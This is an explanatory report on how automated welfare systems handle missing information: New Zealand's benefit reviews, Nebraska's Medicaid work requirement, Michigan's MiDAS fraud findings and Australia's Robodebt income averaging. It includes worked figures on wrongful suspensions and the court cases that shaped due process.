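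The factor of 2.4 is based on the number of cases, not the hours spent on them. The increase in work was probably larger, because MSD also reported that staff had to spend longer on each return, though it published no figure for the time per case. Reporting a change is also not quite the same as needing a staff member. For example, a person handles every Emergency Benefit review, and under Work and Income's *Exceptions when a client declares no change in circumstances for Mandatory Review*, staff can ask some pensioners for more information even if they report no change. Still, Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*, a critical account of the full review, also gives about 80% as the share of reviews that needed staff.

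More people than expected used paper forms, which also added to the work. Only around 46% of reviews came back digitally, Waatea News reports. A routine software patch created more work by disrupting the emails that told clients they had new letters in MyMSD, the ministry's online service. Some may not have known they had to do anything, and more clients contacted the ministry directly while staff were already behind.

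MSD's only explanation for the large forecast error is that many more people had changes to report than it expected. The length of the form may be part of the reason. According to the design table, someone on both the Supported Living Payment and the Accommodation Supplement has to confirm eight kinds of information: boarders, income, hours worked, relationship status, children, assets, housing costs and address. If each had a 5% chance of changing in a year, independently of the others, 34% of clients would have something to report. If each had an 18% chance, 80% would. Rents alone could easily change more often than that, so a forecast can be badly wrong for the whole form even if its estimate for each item looks reasonable.

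An office that has planned for a third of responses to need staff can't handle 80% with a little overtime. Suppose it receives 240 responses a day, expects 80 to need staff and can handle 100. At the actual rate, 192 need staff and the backlog grows by 92 a day. After 22 working days the backlog is more than 20 days' work, so a client who replies on the day the notice arrives may still be waiting at her review date, and she can no longer protect her payment by replying promptly.

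### Counting the people affected

MSD published its counts on 10 September 2026. They cover people whose payments it had suspended because of the backlog.

| | Main benefit | Supplementary assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Clients suspended | 2,460 | 11,990 |
| Average arrears | $390 | $140 |
| Total arrears, estimated | $850,000 | $1.7 million |

Supplementary assistance means payments such as the Accommodation Supplement, which some pensioners and people in work also receive. Waatea News, the source of the totals, reports that the two groups overlap and that the largest arrears on a main benefit were almost $3,000. The number of different people is therefore between 11,990 and 14,450, or roughly 9% to 11% of the reviews carried out by then. The rate among people who responded must have been higher.

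Some of them missed no money, since MSD noted that it had resolved some suspensions before the next payment was due. This may explain why the main-benefit column gives a total of $850,000, when 2,460 people at $390 each would come to about $960,000. The figures would match if the $390 average covered only the roughly 2,200 people who were owed something.

The ministry had to go through 51,000 client files one at a time to get these numbers. It had known for over a year that it could not count such cases any other way. When the member of the public asked in 2025 how many people had lost support and then regained it because the ministry turned out to have their forms, the ministry refused the request, saying any answer would be in individual files.

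For a time, this left ministers without the facts. News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026) reports that in August an opposition MP asked Prime Minister Christopher Luxon whether he was confident that delays had not caused main benefits to be wrongly cancelled. Luxon said yes. The following week Louise Upston, the social development minister, said that no main benefits had been wrongly cut, but then answered "Possibly" when asked whether delays had led to any cuts. Two days later MSD confirmed to the broadcaster RNZ that some people had lost payments despite supplying the information. *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (Crimp, 2026) reports that Luxon apologised but maintained that the original answer was correct at the time.

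The ministry had cleared the backlog by the middle of that month, before it could say whom the delay had hurt.

### The Winter Energy Payment

A second error came to light at almost the same time, and the press often confused the two. MSD had stopped the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating bills, for 16,270 people on New Zealand Superannuation (the state pension) or the Veteran's Pension. Most of them had no connection to the queue.

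The cause was a list in the Act of benefits that continue when a client misses the deadline. MSD must suspend every other benefit the client receives. The list includes the Veteran's Pension and nearly all state pensions, but not the Winter Energy Payment. A pensioner who also got a Disability Allowance and did not return the form would therefore keep the pension but lose the allowance and the winter payment. MSD had not intended the winter payment to stop, and its chief executive, Debbie Power, accepted that the omission was the ministry's fault. The drafters remembered the payment elsewhere in the Act, since another section extends an existing rule on ending it to the new reviews.

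Even with more staff and no backlog, the office would have stopped the winter payments, because the software was applying the law as written. A test comparing the software's decisions with the Act would therefore have found nothing wrong.

The season's payments began on 28 April 2026, and on 30 April a staff member asked why some clients had lost theirs. Staff, clients and MPs' offices raised more questions over the next three months. According to Waatea News, the answer each time was that the system was working as the legislation intended. Senior leaders did not learn of the full problem until 13 August, 105 days after the first query.

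Janet Green, the ministry's general manager of workplace integrity, wrote the review, and David Smol, an independent director, checked it. News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an article written by AI, quotes the review's conclusion that the first queries should have prompted the ministry to "step back" and ask whether the law matched the policy. The ministry had handled each query as a separate case. Staff who answer questions by looking up the rule will keep giving the same correct answer, so someone else has to count how often the same question comes up.

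The first published total was 14,862 people. The review found two more groups, including 588 people who received a form even though MSD had already suspended their supplementary assistance for another reason. The largest amount owed to one person was $301.06, which is less than the average arrears for a main benefit. But the payment is meant for the coldest months, and MSD didn't restore much of it until those months were nearly over.

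Some people were affected by more than one error. The Spinoff's *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* mentions Tom Evison, an 84-year-old pensioner who lost both the Winter Energy Payment and the Disability Allowance through separate mistakes.

### The case for the checks, and the repairs

MSD still defends the checks. It says their purpose is to pay people the right amount, and clients have always had to report changes. Before the Act, MSD could review a benefit but did not have to, so if a client never got in touch, it could not tell whether the payment was still correct. The disclosure statement says some clients will turn out to be owed more, but it also projects that the wider package of automated decisions will save $158 million over five years after costs, mainly by reducing or ending payments.

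The 80% figure gives this argument some support, because if four in five respondents had something to correct, the ministry's records were poor. But a correction may not change what someone is due, and MSD has not published how many of those reports raised a payment, lowered it or left it unchanged. It expects later rounds to take less staff time because the records will be more up to date. That seems likely for stale records, but rents and disability costs will still change every year.

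The threat of stopping payment also gives people a reason to reply to the letter, which many might otherwise ignore. But it can have no further effect on people who have already replied, and continuing to pay them would have cost the public little. The ministry owed them the arrears of about $2.55 million anyway. The extra cost would have been any overpayments to clients whose changes reduced their entitlement, for the weeks until staff reached their forms.

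MSD has restored the payments, repaid the arrears, apologised and put more staff on the checks. It will not compensate people for wrongly suspended benefits, because the Social Security Act does not authorise it to. Anyone who borrowed to cover the gap or paid late fees bears those costs themselves.

The review made four recommendations, all of which MSD has accepted:

- amend the law to protect the Winter Energy Payment
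- check more carefully that legislation and computer systems carry out the intended policy
- monitor complaints and emerging problems after a change goes live
- improve workload forecasts and have independent people challenge them

These deal directly with the winter payment and the bad forecast. As Waatea News lists them, none would keep the carer's money coming while her form is pending. If the next forecast is also too low, she could lose her payment in the same way, unless MSD adds the missing row to its table.

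Critics put more weight on politics. Labour's *Luxon and Upston need to apologise to Kiwis* (2026) blames the lack of a select committee stage and the loss of up to 700 jobs at the ministry. Labour is the main opposition party and released the statement two months before an election. A committee might well have spotted the gap, since a member of the public had described the problem before the bill appeared. The effect of the job cuts is harder to judge, because a factor of 2.4 would probably have overwhelmed a larger workforce too.

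### New deadlines since the review

Parliament had meanwhile passed another law with similar deadlines, the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026*. It became law on 5 June, ten weeks before MSD's leaders understood what had gone wrong with the winter payments. Part of it, in force since 4 September, concerns parents whose benefit depends on a child who is turning 18. For some discretionary benefits, MSD must suspend payment from the first payment period after the birthday until it has decided whether the parent still qualifies. If it is "unable to determine" this within eight weeks, it must cancel the benefit.

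The law here covers cases MSD has not yet decided, but it leaves the parent without the benefit during the delay. MSD must ask for the relevant information at least 20 working days before the birthday where possible, and must carry out its review promptly. But the provision treats a parent who sent nothing the same as one whose papers nobody has read. A parent who qualifies can have the benefit restored as if MSD had never suspended it.

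Another part, which took effect on 30 November, covers medical evidence for benefits such as the Supported Living Payment. Clients whose evidence has a review date must make sure that MSD receives an update before that date. The Act defines the update as evidence satisfactory to MSD and "accepted by" it, so a certificate that arrives on time but sits unopened may not count.

Hickey (2026), a disability advocate, warned readers of *On a Benefit?* ten days before the deadline that MSD can use automated decisions to stop payment when someone has not responded in time. A client can ask for more time but should ask before the current evidence expires, because once payment has stopped, MSD generally wants a new certificate or updated information first. Hickey also advised people to keep proof that they had sent the certificate and to check that the ministry had it.

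## Medicaid renewals and work requirements in the United States

Unlike New Zealand's ministry, which cut off people who had answered its letters, the American states that run Medicaid mostly cut off people who have not answered. A state writes to many of them only because its software could not confirm that they still qualify. In 2026 Nebraska began using its software to confirm that people work, too. American law on what someone should receive during a dispute is much older than these systems.

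### Hearings before and after a stop

*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New Yorkers whose welfare payments the city had stopped or was about to stop. The city gave seven days' notice and accepted written objections, but it held a hearing only after payments had stopped. The Supreme Court ruled that due process required the hearing before then. The city had to give its reasons in advance and let recipients appear in person, bring a lawyer, present evidence and question hostile witnesses. An impartial official had to decide the case on that evidence and explain the decision, and the city had to keep paying until then.

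Justice William Brennan's opinion in *Goldberg* rested on the harm of stopping aid during a dispute. Doing so could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and someone searching for food would struggle to fight a bureaucracy. Brennan accepted that the city would pay some ineligible people as a result and recover little of the money. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, predicted that an agency that could not easily stop payments would investigate people exhaustively before starting them. This would delay aid to new applicants, whom the ruling did not protect because they were not yet receiving payments.

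Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court replaced this fixed answer with a balance. George Eldridge had been drawing Social Security disability benefits when officials concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that the disability had ended. The Court allowed them to stop payment before any hearing. Judges now weigh the person's interest in the benefit, the risk of error under the existing procedure (and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it), and the government's interest, including cost. Treated as arithmetic, which the Court did not attempt, an extra safeguard is worth having if

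$$(e_0-e_1)\,s>c,$$

where $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the error rates without and with it, $s$ is the harm from a wrongful stop, and $c$ is the cost per case, including benefits paid to ineligible people while they wait. If an earlier hearing lowers the error rate from 10% to 4%, and a wrongful stop does $5,000 of harm, the hearing is worthwhile at anything under $300.

The Court set $s$ lower for disability benefits than for welfare because eligibility does not depend on poverty, and because a person who later wins receives full back payments. Brennan, this time in dissent, pointed out that Eldridge's family had already lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

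Medicaid is closer to *Goldberg*, because federal regulations require each state's hearing system to meet that case's standards. A state must normally give at least ten days' notice before it ends coverage. If the enrollee requests a hearing before the end date, coverage continues until the decision, with a narrow exception for disputes purely about law or policy. If she loses, the state may try to recover what it spent on her care in the meantime.

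Letting an enrollee keep her coverage during an appeal is generous, but she has to ask for it, often within about ten days. A person who has moved and never sees the notice loses coverage on the stated date. A rejected applicant can also appeal, but has no coverage to continue. Winning later also helps a patient less than it helps someone owed cash, since the state can pay an old hospital bill but can't provide a scan on the day it was needed.

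### Renewing people without a form

States try to avoid most of these disputes by renewing people automatically. This is called *ex parte* renewal because the state does it without hearing from the enrollee.

1. Before coverage expires, the state checks data it can already obtain, such as wage records and files from other benefit programmes.
2. If the data show that she is still eligible, the state renews her coverage and tells her so. She need do nothing unless the information is wrong.
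3. If the data do not settle the matter, the state sends her a form and at least 30 days to return it with any proof.
4. If she replies, the state decides on what she has sent.
5. If she does not reply, her coverage ends after a further notice. For 90 days she can still send the form without starting a new application.

The fourth step should protect someone like the New Zealand carer with the unread form, because Medicaid coverage must continue until the state finds her ineligible. At the fifth step, however, the state ends her coverage if she does not respond, without learning whether she was eligible. It records a *procedural termination*, meaning that she lost coverage because she did not complete the process.

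*A Closer Look at Nebraska*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives an idea of how much renewals depend on data checks. Of the people who kept their coverage in September 2025, before the work rules took effect, Nebraska renewed 88% ex parte, using data checks without asking them for anything. The average for the previous six months was 69%. Per 1,000 successful renewals, 120 people had to supply something at the September rate, compared with 310 at the earlier average. Of those who lost coverage that September, 53% lost it for procedural reasons.

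### The renewals of 2023 and 2024

The largest trial of this procedure followed the pandemic. From March 2020, Congress gave states extra money if they kept almost everyone enrolled. That condition ended in March 2023, and states began rechecking the eligibility of more than 90 million people. By 13 December 2023, 71% of those dropped had lost coverage for procedural reasons, according to KFF figures in the Omaha Daily Record. When most states had finished in 2024, about 25 million people had lost coverage, 69% of them for procedural reasons.

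That is about 17 million people whose eligibility the states had not determined. Some had moved or found a job with insurance, and saw no reason to return the form. Others were eligible but could not get their paperwork through. The 69% includes both groups, so it shows how many procedural terminations could have been wrongful but does not estimate how many were.

A state is much more clearly wrong to stop coverage when its system tests a whole household instead of each person. In August 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, warned states that some of their systems were doing this. Children can usually qualify at higher family incomes than their parents. Suppose the limit is 138% of the federal poverty line for a mother and 200% for her son, and the family's income is 160%. The state has enough data to renew the son, but a system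 that handles the family as one case can't renew the mother, so it sends a form for both of them. If nobody returns it, both lose coverage.

CMS told states with this fault to pause procedural terminations for the people affected, restore their coverage and repair the systems. In September it announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had the fault, and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would regain coverage.

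The software did not decide the cases of some children it had enough information to approve, so their families received letters they should not have needed to answer. Children lost their insurance if their families did not reply, even when the records were correct and no one had made a false statement. If the default had been to keep covering people who did not reply, the same fault would mostly have led to unnecessary letters.

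### What a state must now confirm

The budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025 requires most states to add a work test to Medicaid by 1 January 2027. CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the detailed regulations on 1 June, describes the test, which applies to adults aged 19 to 64 in Medicaid's expansion group and in some similar programmes. They must spend 80 hours a month on work, community service or a work programme, or study at least half-time, or earn at least $580 a month.

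The earnings threshold equals 80 hours of pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, so someone earning $15 an hour reaches it in 39 hours. This is lenient towards better-paid workers. It is also easier to check with software, because wage records generally show earnings rather than hours.

NASDDDS, an association of state disability agencies, quotes CMS guidance in *CMCS Issues CIB Summarizing Community Engagement Statutory Requirements* that lets a state ask for documents only if reliable information already available cannot establish whether a person complies with the work requirement or is exempt. This information includes payroll data, payments to doctors, and college enrolment records. If it is not enough, the state sends a notice of noncompliance and allows 30 calendar days to show that the person complies or is exempt, during which an enrollee stays covered. After that, the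 state may end an enrollee's coverage or refuse an applicant, and either can apply again at any time.

The name of that notice is unfortunate because the state sends it both to people who have failed the test and to people it lacks data on. A woman who works for cash, for example, gets the same letter as one who does not work.

Exemptions vary greatly in how easily software can find them. The following comparison is a rough guide, since the available databases differ between states.

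| Ground for passing | What the state may already have | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Earning $580 a month | Wages reported by employers | Cash work and self-employment |
| Community service | Perhaps a partner organisation's records | Informal volunteering |
| Caring for a disabled relative | The relative's benefit records | Who provides the care |
| Pregnancy | Claims for prenatal visits | A pregnancy before the first visit |
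| Medical frailty | Diagnoses and treatment that Medicaid paid for | New diagnoses, and applicants with no Medicaid history |
| Living in a disaster area | Address and date | An out-of-date address |

The hardest exemption is probably medical frailty, which covers people whose health seriously limits their ability to comply. A diagnosis alone may not show how ill someone is, and a person too ill to work may also be too ill to deal with the state's letter. NASDDDS's *Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* quotes a provision of the rule that lets people declare their own frailty once per enrolment period, under penalty of perjury. At the next scheduled renewal, the state must confirm the frailty from data or, if it can't, demand documents. Self-declaration therefore helps someone with a recent diagnosis, but it only postpones the problem for someone with a chronic illness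 and sparse records.

Disaster exceptions are much simpler. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* lists three short-term hardship exceptions in Nebraska. One, prompted by a plant closure, applies automatically to anyone who has lived in Dawson County since February 2026. The others cover five counties hit by wildfires and eight hit by storms and floods. If someone in a covered county has already lost coverage, the state reprocesses the case without waiting for them to act, according to the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Work Requirements*. The state can correct its mistake this way because it knows exactly whom the exception covers.

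The period over which states look for a qualifying month also matters. In Nebraska DHHS's *Medicaid Work Requirements HCBS Providers Update*, a member whose year ends on 31 July 2026 can qualify through activity in a month as far back as August 2025. From 2027 the state will renew people every six months and look back only six. Take someone with irregular work who has a 20% chance of earning $580 in any given month. The chance of having no qualifying month is

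$$0.8^{12}\approx 7\%\qquad\text{over a year, and}\qquad 0.8^{6}\approx 26\%\qquad\text{over six months.}$$

With two such tests a year, this person has about a 46% chance of failing at least one. This calculation treats each month as independent, but periods without work tend to last, so the real risk for a seasonal worker could be higher, although CMS allows a different income calculation for seasonal work.

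### Nebraska goes first

Nebraska began applying the work requirement to new applicants on 1 May 2026, a month before CMS issued its rule, and to existing enrollees on 1 July. About 70,000 people in the state are subject to it. By the end of August, at least 1,090 people had lost coverage or failed to get it because of the requirement, according to the first results, reported in Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026). *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements*, by the advocacy group Nebraska Appleseed, splits that total into 557 applicants and 533 enrollees.

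| | Applicants refused | Enrollees dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Total under the work rule | 557 | 533 |
| Did not supply the requested information | 84%, about 470 | 92%, about 490 |
| All other cases, including people found not to comply | About 90 | About 40 |

The numbers of people in the lower rows are based on the assumption that both percentages refer to the totals above them. If that is correct, the state could have found only about 130 people noncompliant, and the other 960 or so fell out of the process before the state reached a finding.

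The Georgetown centre concludes that most people lost out because of red tape and not because they weren't working. The first claim is well supported, but the data don't establish the second, because nobody knows what the missing documents would have shown. Some of the 960 probably had no qualifying activity and saw no point in replying.

The centre's data on successful renewals suggest that the automated checks work well for people with wages. Of 2,449 enrollees who qualified through an activity, 97% met the income threshold. Only about 70 qualified through hours of work, study, volunteering or anything else. Such people may be rare, or their activities may be harder to prove, and the count of those who passed does not show which. Exemptions mattered more than work overall, since 61% of those who kept coverage were exempt, mainly as parents or because they were medically frail.

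Nebraska considers the launch a success. In NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026), health department spokesperson Jeff Powell said that 86% of affected applicants met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion, and that 93% of enrollees kept their coverage. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the state can confirm that about three-quarters of the people subject to the requirement comply with it. Staff also review denials several times, according to Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026), an interview with the state's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski.

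Nebraska's overall success rate is high largely because most people never had to submit forms. If the 533 enrollees dropped were 7% of those checked, the state had checked roughly 7,600 people. If it settled three-quarters of those cases using data, about 1,900 people had to send something in, and 28% of them lost coverage.

The applicants' figure is also uncertain, because Nebraska refused another 4,434 applicants for "any other reason" and has not explained what that covers. The 86% pass rate implies that about 4,000 applicants were affected and about 3,400 of them passed. If all the unexplained refusals also stemmed from the work test, the pass rate would be about 41%. That is surely too low, because many of these people must have been ineligible on ordinary grounds such as income, but if even a quarter of the refusals stemmed from the work test, the rate would fall to 67%.

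Even on the state's own figures, new applicants failed twice as often as enrollees, 14% versus 7%. A new applicant may have no medical claims for the software to search, and has to go without coverage while sorting out the documents. Black had predicted in his dissent that new applicants would face a heavier burden, though for a different reason.

Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old from Omaha, was already enrolled in Medicaid. McCreary told NPR that a hospital had called to say that Medicaid no longer covered McCreary's appointments. A call centre then said that McCreary had not met the work requirement. McCreary had recently learned of a cancer in one kidney, and also had diabetes, a chronic lung disease and a long history of addiction. "I can't walk. I can hardly breathe," McCreary said. McCreary cancelled a CT scan and other tests and missed the chance to see a visiting doctor for another month.

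By that account, McCreary had a strong claim to the frailty exemption. The state might have found supporting evidence in its own payment records, but the cancer was diagnosed only in June, and medical bills take time to reach the state. That delay is a reason to ask the patient or the hospital before ending coverage. Call centre staff who can only repeat that someone has not met the requirement add little to the software's answer.

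Clinics and advocates told NPR that poor training and too few staff caused many of the problems. Governor Jim Pillen had said in December 2025 that the state would not add workers for the new rules, and he imposed a government-wide hiring freeze in July 2026, the same month checks on existing enrollees began. Nebraska did budget $8.2 million over two years for contractors to carry out the work requirement and other Medicaid changes, including more frequent renewals, or about $59 a year for each person subject to the requirement.

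Forecasters expect far larger losses, and Michigan Public gives an estimate of 30,000 people in Nebraska by 2028. At 7% per renewal, with two renewals a year and nobody returning, it would take about four years for 30,000 of the 70,000 to drop out, so the estimate looks high given the early numbers, unless it counts many people who never enroll. But those numbers come from two months of renewals with a twelve-month look-back, and the shorter look-back could raise that 7% rate.

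The autumn's losses may be hard to see as they happen. Nebraska is one of 16 states where the only enrolment figures for this group are federal and arrive six months late, so the losses will start to appear in spring 2027. The private insurers that manage the coverage will know much sooner, because the state sends them lists of the people it has dropped and stops paying for them.

### The case for a strict deadline

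Those payments to insurers are a good reason not to continue coverage forever. The state pays a monthly amount for each enrollee, whether or not that person sees a doctor, so someone who has moved to another state or is insured through a new job can cost Medicaid money while getting nothing from it. Ending that person's coverage after an unanswered letter saves public money and harms nobody. As in New Zealand, a deadline also gives people a reason to reply.

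Supporters of the work test told Tradeoffs that it will help people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years. The California Hospital Association's *HPA Summary of Medicaid Community Engagement IFC* cites a federal study that estimates it could reduce the number of people in poverty by up to 2.9 million, depending on conditions such as job availability. Mehmet Oz, who heads CMS, wants proof rather than just people's word. "We don't like self-attesting", he said in KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*.

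Demanding documents from everyone whose eligibility the data cannot confirm screens out eligible people who struggle with paperwork along with people who are ineligible. Relying on self-declaration also raises a reasonable concern, since people can make false statements undetected if nobody checks. The government saves just as much by dropping an eligible person as an ineligible one, so the $325 billion in savings doesn't measure how accurate the process is. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the policy will leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034.

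The best earlier evidence comes from Arkansas, which ran a work requirement for nine months from 2018 until a federal judge ruled it unlawful. More than 18,000 people lost coverage, nearly a quarter of those subject to the requirement. KFF Health News reports that most lost it because they failed to submit paperwork correctly and on time, not because they failed to meet the work requirement. Tradeoffs reports that research on earlier work requirements found no increase in the number of people with jobs. If that holds again, the deadlines will save money mainly by reducing coverage.

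How strict a state should be also depends on what share of the people who don't respond are eligible. Under the stop-or-continue calculation for pending cases, ending coverage makes sense when that share is small, but the case for it weakens considerably as the share grows. Neither Nebraska's data nor the post-pandemic figures include this share. A state could estimate it by contacting a random sample of nonrespondents before ending anyone's coverage. A sample of 400 people would give an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points, if the state reached nearly all of them.

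### A trial run with coverage continuing

On 13 November 2026 CMS announced an optional "hold harmless" period for states through 30 June 2027. A state that opts in must still assess whether people meet the work requirement, but it will not refuse or drop an otherwise eligible person solely for failing it. KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) notes that many people who would have gone without coverage because they could not navigate the process will temporarily be able to get and keep it.

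During a trial, the state runs the software with a "continue" default, so people whose eligibility it can't confirm stay enrolled. The state can then contact them to find out why the data failed. It could discover, for instance, that most of them are self-employed, and look for a better source of income data before anyone loses insurance. Under enforcement, a state that wrongly drops someone learns of its mistake only if that person appeals, reapplies or contacts a reporter.

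CMS recommends that states use the time to increase automated verification, write clearer notices and test how their systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting information. In its announcement, CMS does not ask states to measure how many of the people they would have dropped were complying or exempt. Without that figure, a state could improve its process during the trial and still not know how many people to expect to lose coverage wrongly in July.

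The trial will probably leave more cases unconfirmed than real enforcement would, because people who know they will keep their coverage have less reason to answer a letter. States can partly correct for this by following up with people who did not respond and recording why.

The protection is also limited to people who are "otherwise eligible", so a state must still establish everything else, such as income and residence. NASDDDS's *CMS Guidance on 6 Month Redeterminations* describes a separate requirement to renew most of the same adults every six months from January 2027, twice as often as before. Someone could keep coverage despite providing no information about work, then lose it for not returning a form about income.

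States will also have to plan for the end of the trial. Suppose a state keeps a new group of 1,000 unconfirmed people enrolled each month from January to June. If it waits for their next six-monthly renewals, it will recheck January's group in July, February's in August, and so on. If it rechecks everyone as soon as enforcement begins, staff will face 6,000 difficult cases at once.

Arkansas had already planned something similar. *Nebraska's Rushed Implementation of Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*, from the advocacy group Families USA, mentions a soft launch in Arkansas from July 2026, in which the state would run the checks without disenrolling anyone.

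States have until 11 December 2026 to decide whether to enforce the Medicaid work requirement from January (Galewitz, 2026, *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*). The list of states that will delay enforcement is not yet final, but by 20 November four states, including Connecticut and California, planned to do so (Casolo, 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*). Congress may intervene before the delay ends. Democrats won majorities in the November elections and have said they will vote to repeal the Medicaid changes within their first 100 hours in January, though Trump could veto the repeal.

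## Fraud detection in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands

Between 2013 and 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment agency treated an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a finding of fraud, whereas a Medicaid agency that gets no reply to its letter ends the person's coverage without accusing them of anything. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against people who did not answer its letters. The Dutch tax authority stopped childcare benefits while staff reviewed claims that software had marked as risky. Each agency lacked some information, and what it did next depended on a default.

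| System | What the agency lacked | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2013–2015 | The claimant's explanation of a mismatch | Found fraud |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Checked earnings for each fortnight | Calculated a debt from an average |
| Australian payment cancellations, 2022–2024 | A decision on whether cancelling was appropriate | Cancelled the payment |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Proof that a high-risk claim was correct | Stopped payment and sent the claim to staff |

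### Michigan's questionnaire

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared the earnings claimants reported with the wages employers reported paying them. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software spread a claimant's income for a quarter evenly over the weeks, even if the claimant had truthfully reported no income in some of them.

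Suppose a cook earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. The software spreads her wages evenly over the quarter, which comes to $500 a week. Her accurate statement that she earned nothing in those eight weeks then looks false, and the software flags her claim.

1. The software sends her a multiple-choice questionnaire. It can also put a stop on her payments at this stage, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023).
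2. She has 10 days to reply if she deals with the agency online, or 14 days if she uses paper.
3. If she misses the deadline, the software finds against her by default. Certain answers have the same effect. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information.
4. The finding ends her benefits immediately. She must repay the supposed overpayment with a penalty of four times the amount, so a $1,000 overpayment becomes a $5,000 debt. The state can take the money from her wages or tax refunds.

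Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of a federal appeal, adds that the questionnaire did not explain why the software had flagged the claim. The cook would have had to guess that an average had caused the flag. In another opinion, the district court noted that staff could take over any stage except generating the questionnaire, but that the process could finish without them.

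Not responding to an accusation was weak evidence of fraud. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to properly notify people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. People who had found a new job and stopped claiming would also have had little reason to check an old benefits account.

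The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from a state review of some of the 53,633 cases that the system flagged between late 2013 and mid-2015 (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The auditor's figure of 92% comes from appeals, in which officials upheld only 8% of fraud findings. People with good evidence are probably more likely to appeal, so that figure alone would exaggerate the overall error rate.

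The agency's record was much better in another batch of about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Of the cases reviewed by May 2017, staff confirmed the fraud finding in 52.5% and reversed it in 47.5%, so the 93% should not be applied to all 53,633 cases. The agency later put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). If they all come from the flagged cases, the overall error rate was roughly 75%.

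The state settled a class action for $20 million, and a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than eight years after the period of fully automated findings ended. According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), about 3,000 people are sharing the money, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

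Those 3,000 are about 7.5% of the people wrongly accused. The settlement covered people who had been forced to pay, or had lost a tax refund, without a chance to defend themselves. People who lost benefits but had no money taken by the state did not qualify, even if going without benefits had cost them more than a seized refund would have.

### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt, which began in 2015, to recover overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The department had records of the income people reported each fortnight while on benefits and of their annual income from tax records. Benefits depend on fortnightly income, so the annual figure can show that something may be wrong but not whether anyone was overpaid.

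The department divided the annual figure by 26 anyway. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, it then based debts on the difference between this average and the income people had actually reported. If $y_t$ is the income reported in fortnight $t$, $\bar y$ is the annual average, and $B(y)$ is the benefit due at income $y$, the supposed debt is

$$D=\sum_t\bigl[B(y_t)-B(\bar y)\bigr],$$

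where the sum covers only the fortnights in which the person received benefits.

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then stops work and claims benefits for the second half. Her annual income is $26,000. In this simplified example, the full benefit is $700 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200.

| | Using her reports | Using the average |
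|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $700 | $300 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $9,100 | $3,900 |

She received $9,100, so the average produces a debt of $5,200. Her true overpayment is zero.

The method works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. When earnings vary, it can also miss real overpayments. If a person on benefits all year earns $400 every second fortnight and nothing in between, the average is $200, so the formula shows the full benefit as due every time. Under these rules, it should fall to $600 in the fortnights with work. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme, points out that students are especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

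The student could avoid the debt by replying to the department's letter with her fortnightly earnings, which might mean finding payslips from five years earlier. If she did not reply, or no longer had the records, the department used the average. Her failure to reply was not evidence of when she had earned the money. The department already had her fortnightly reports and could have kept using them until it had better evidence.

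Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, delivered her report in July 2023. In its preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". She also found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and had traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money". Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted both findings in his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued the day he received the report.

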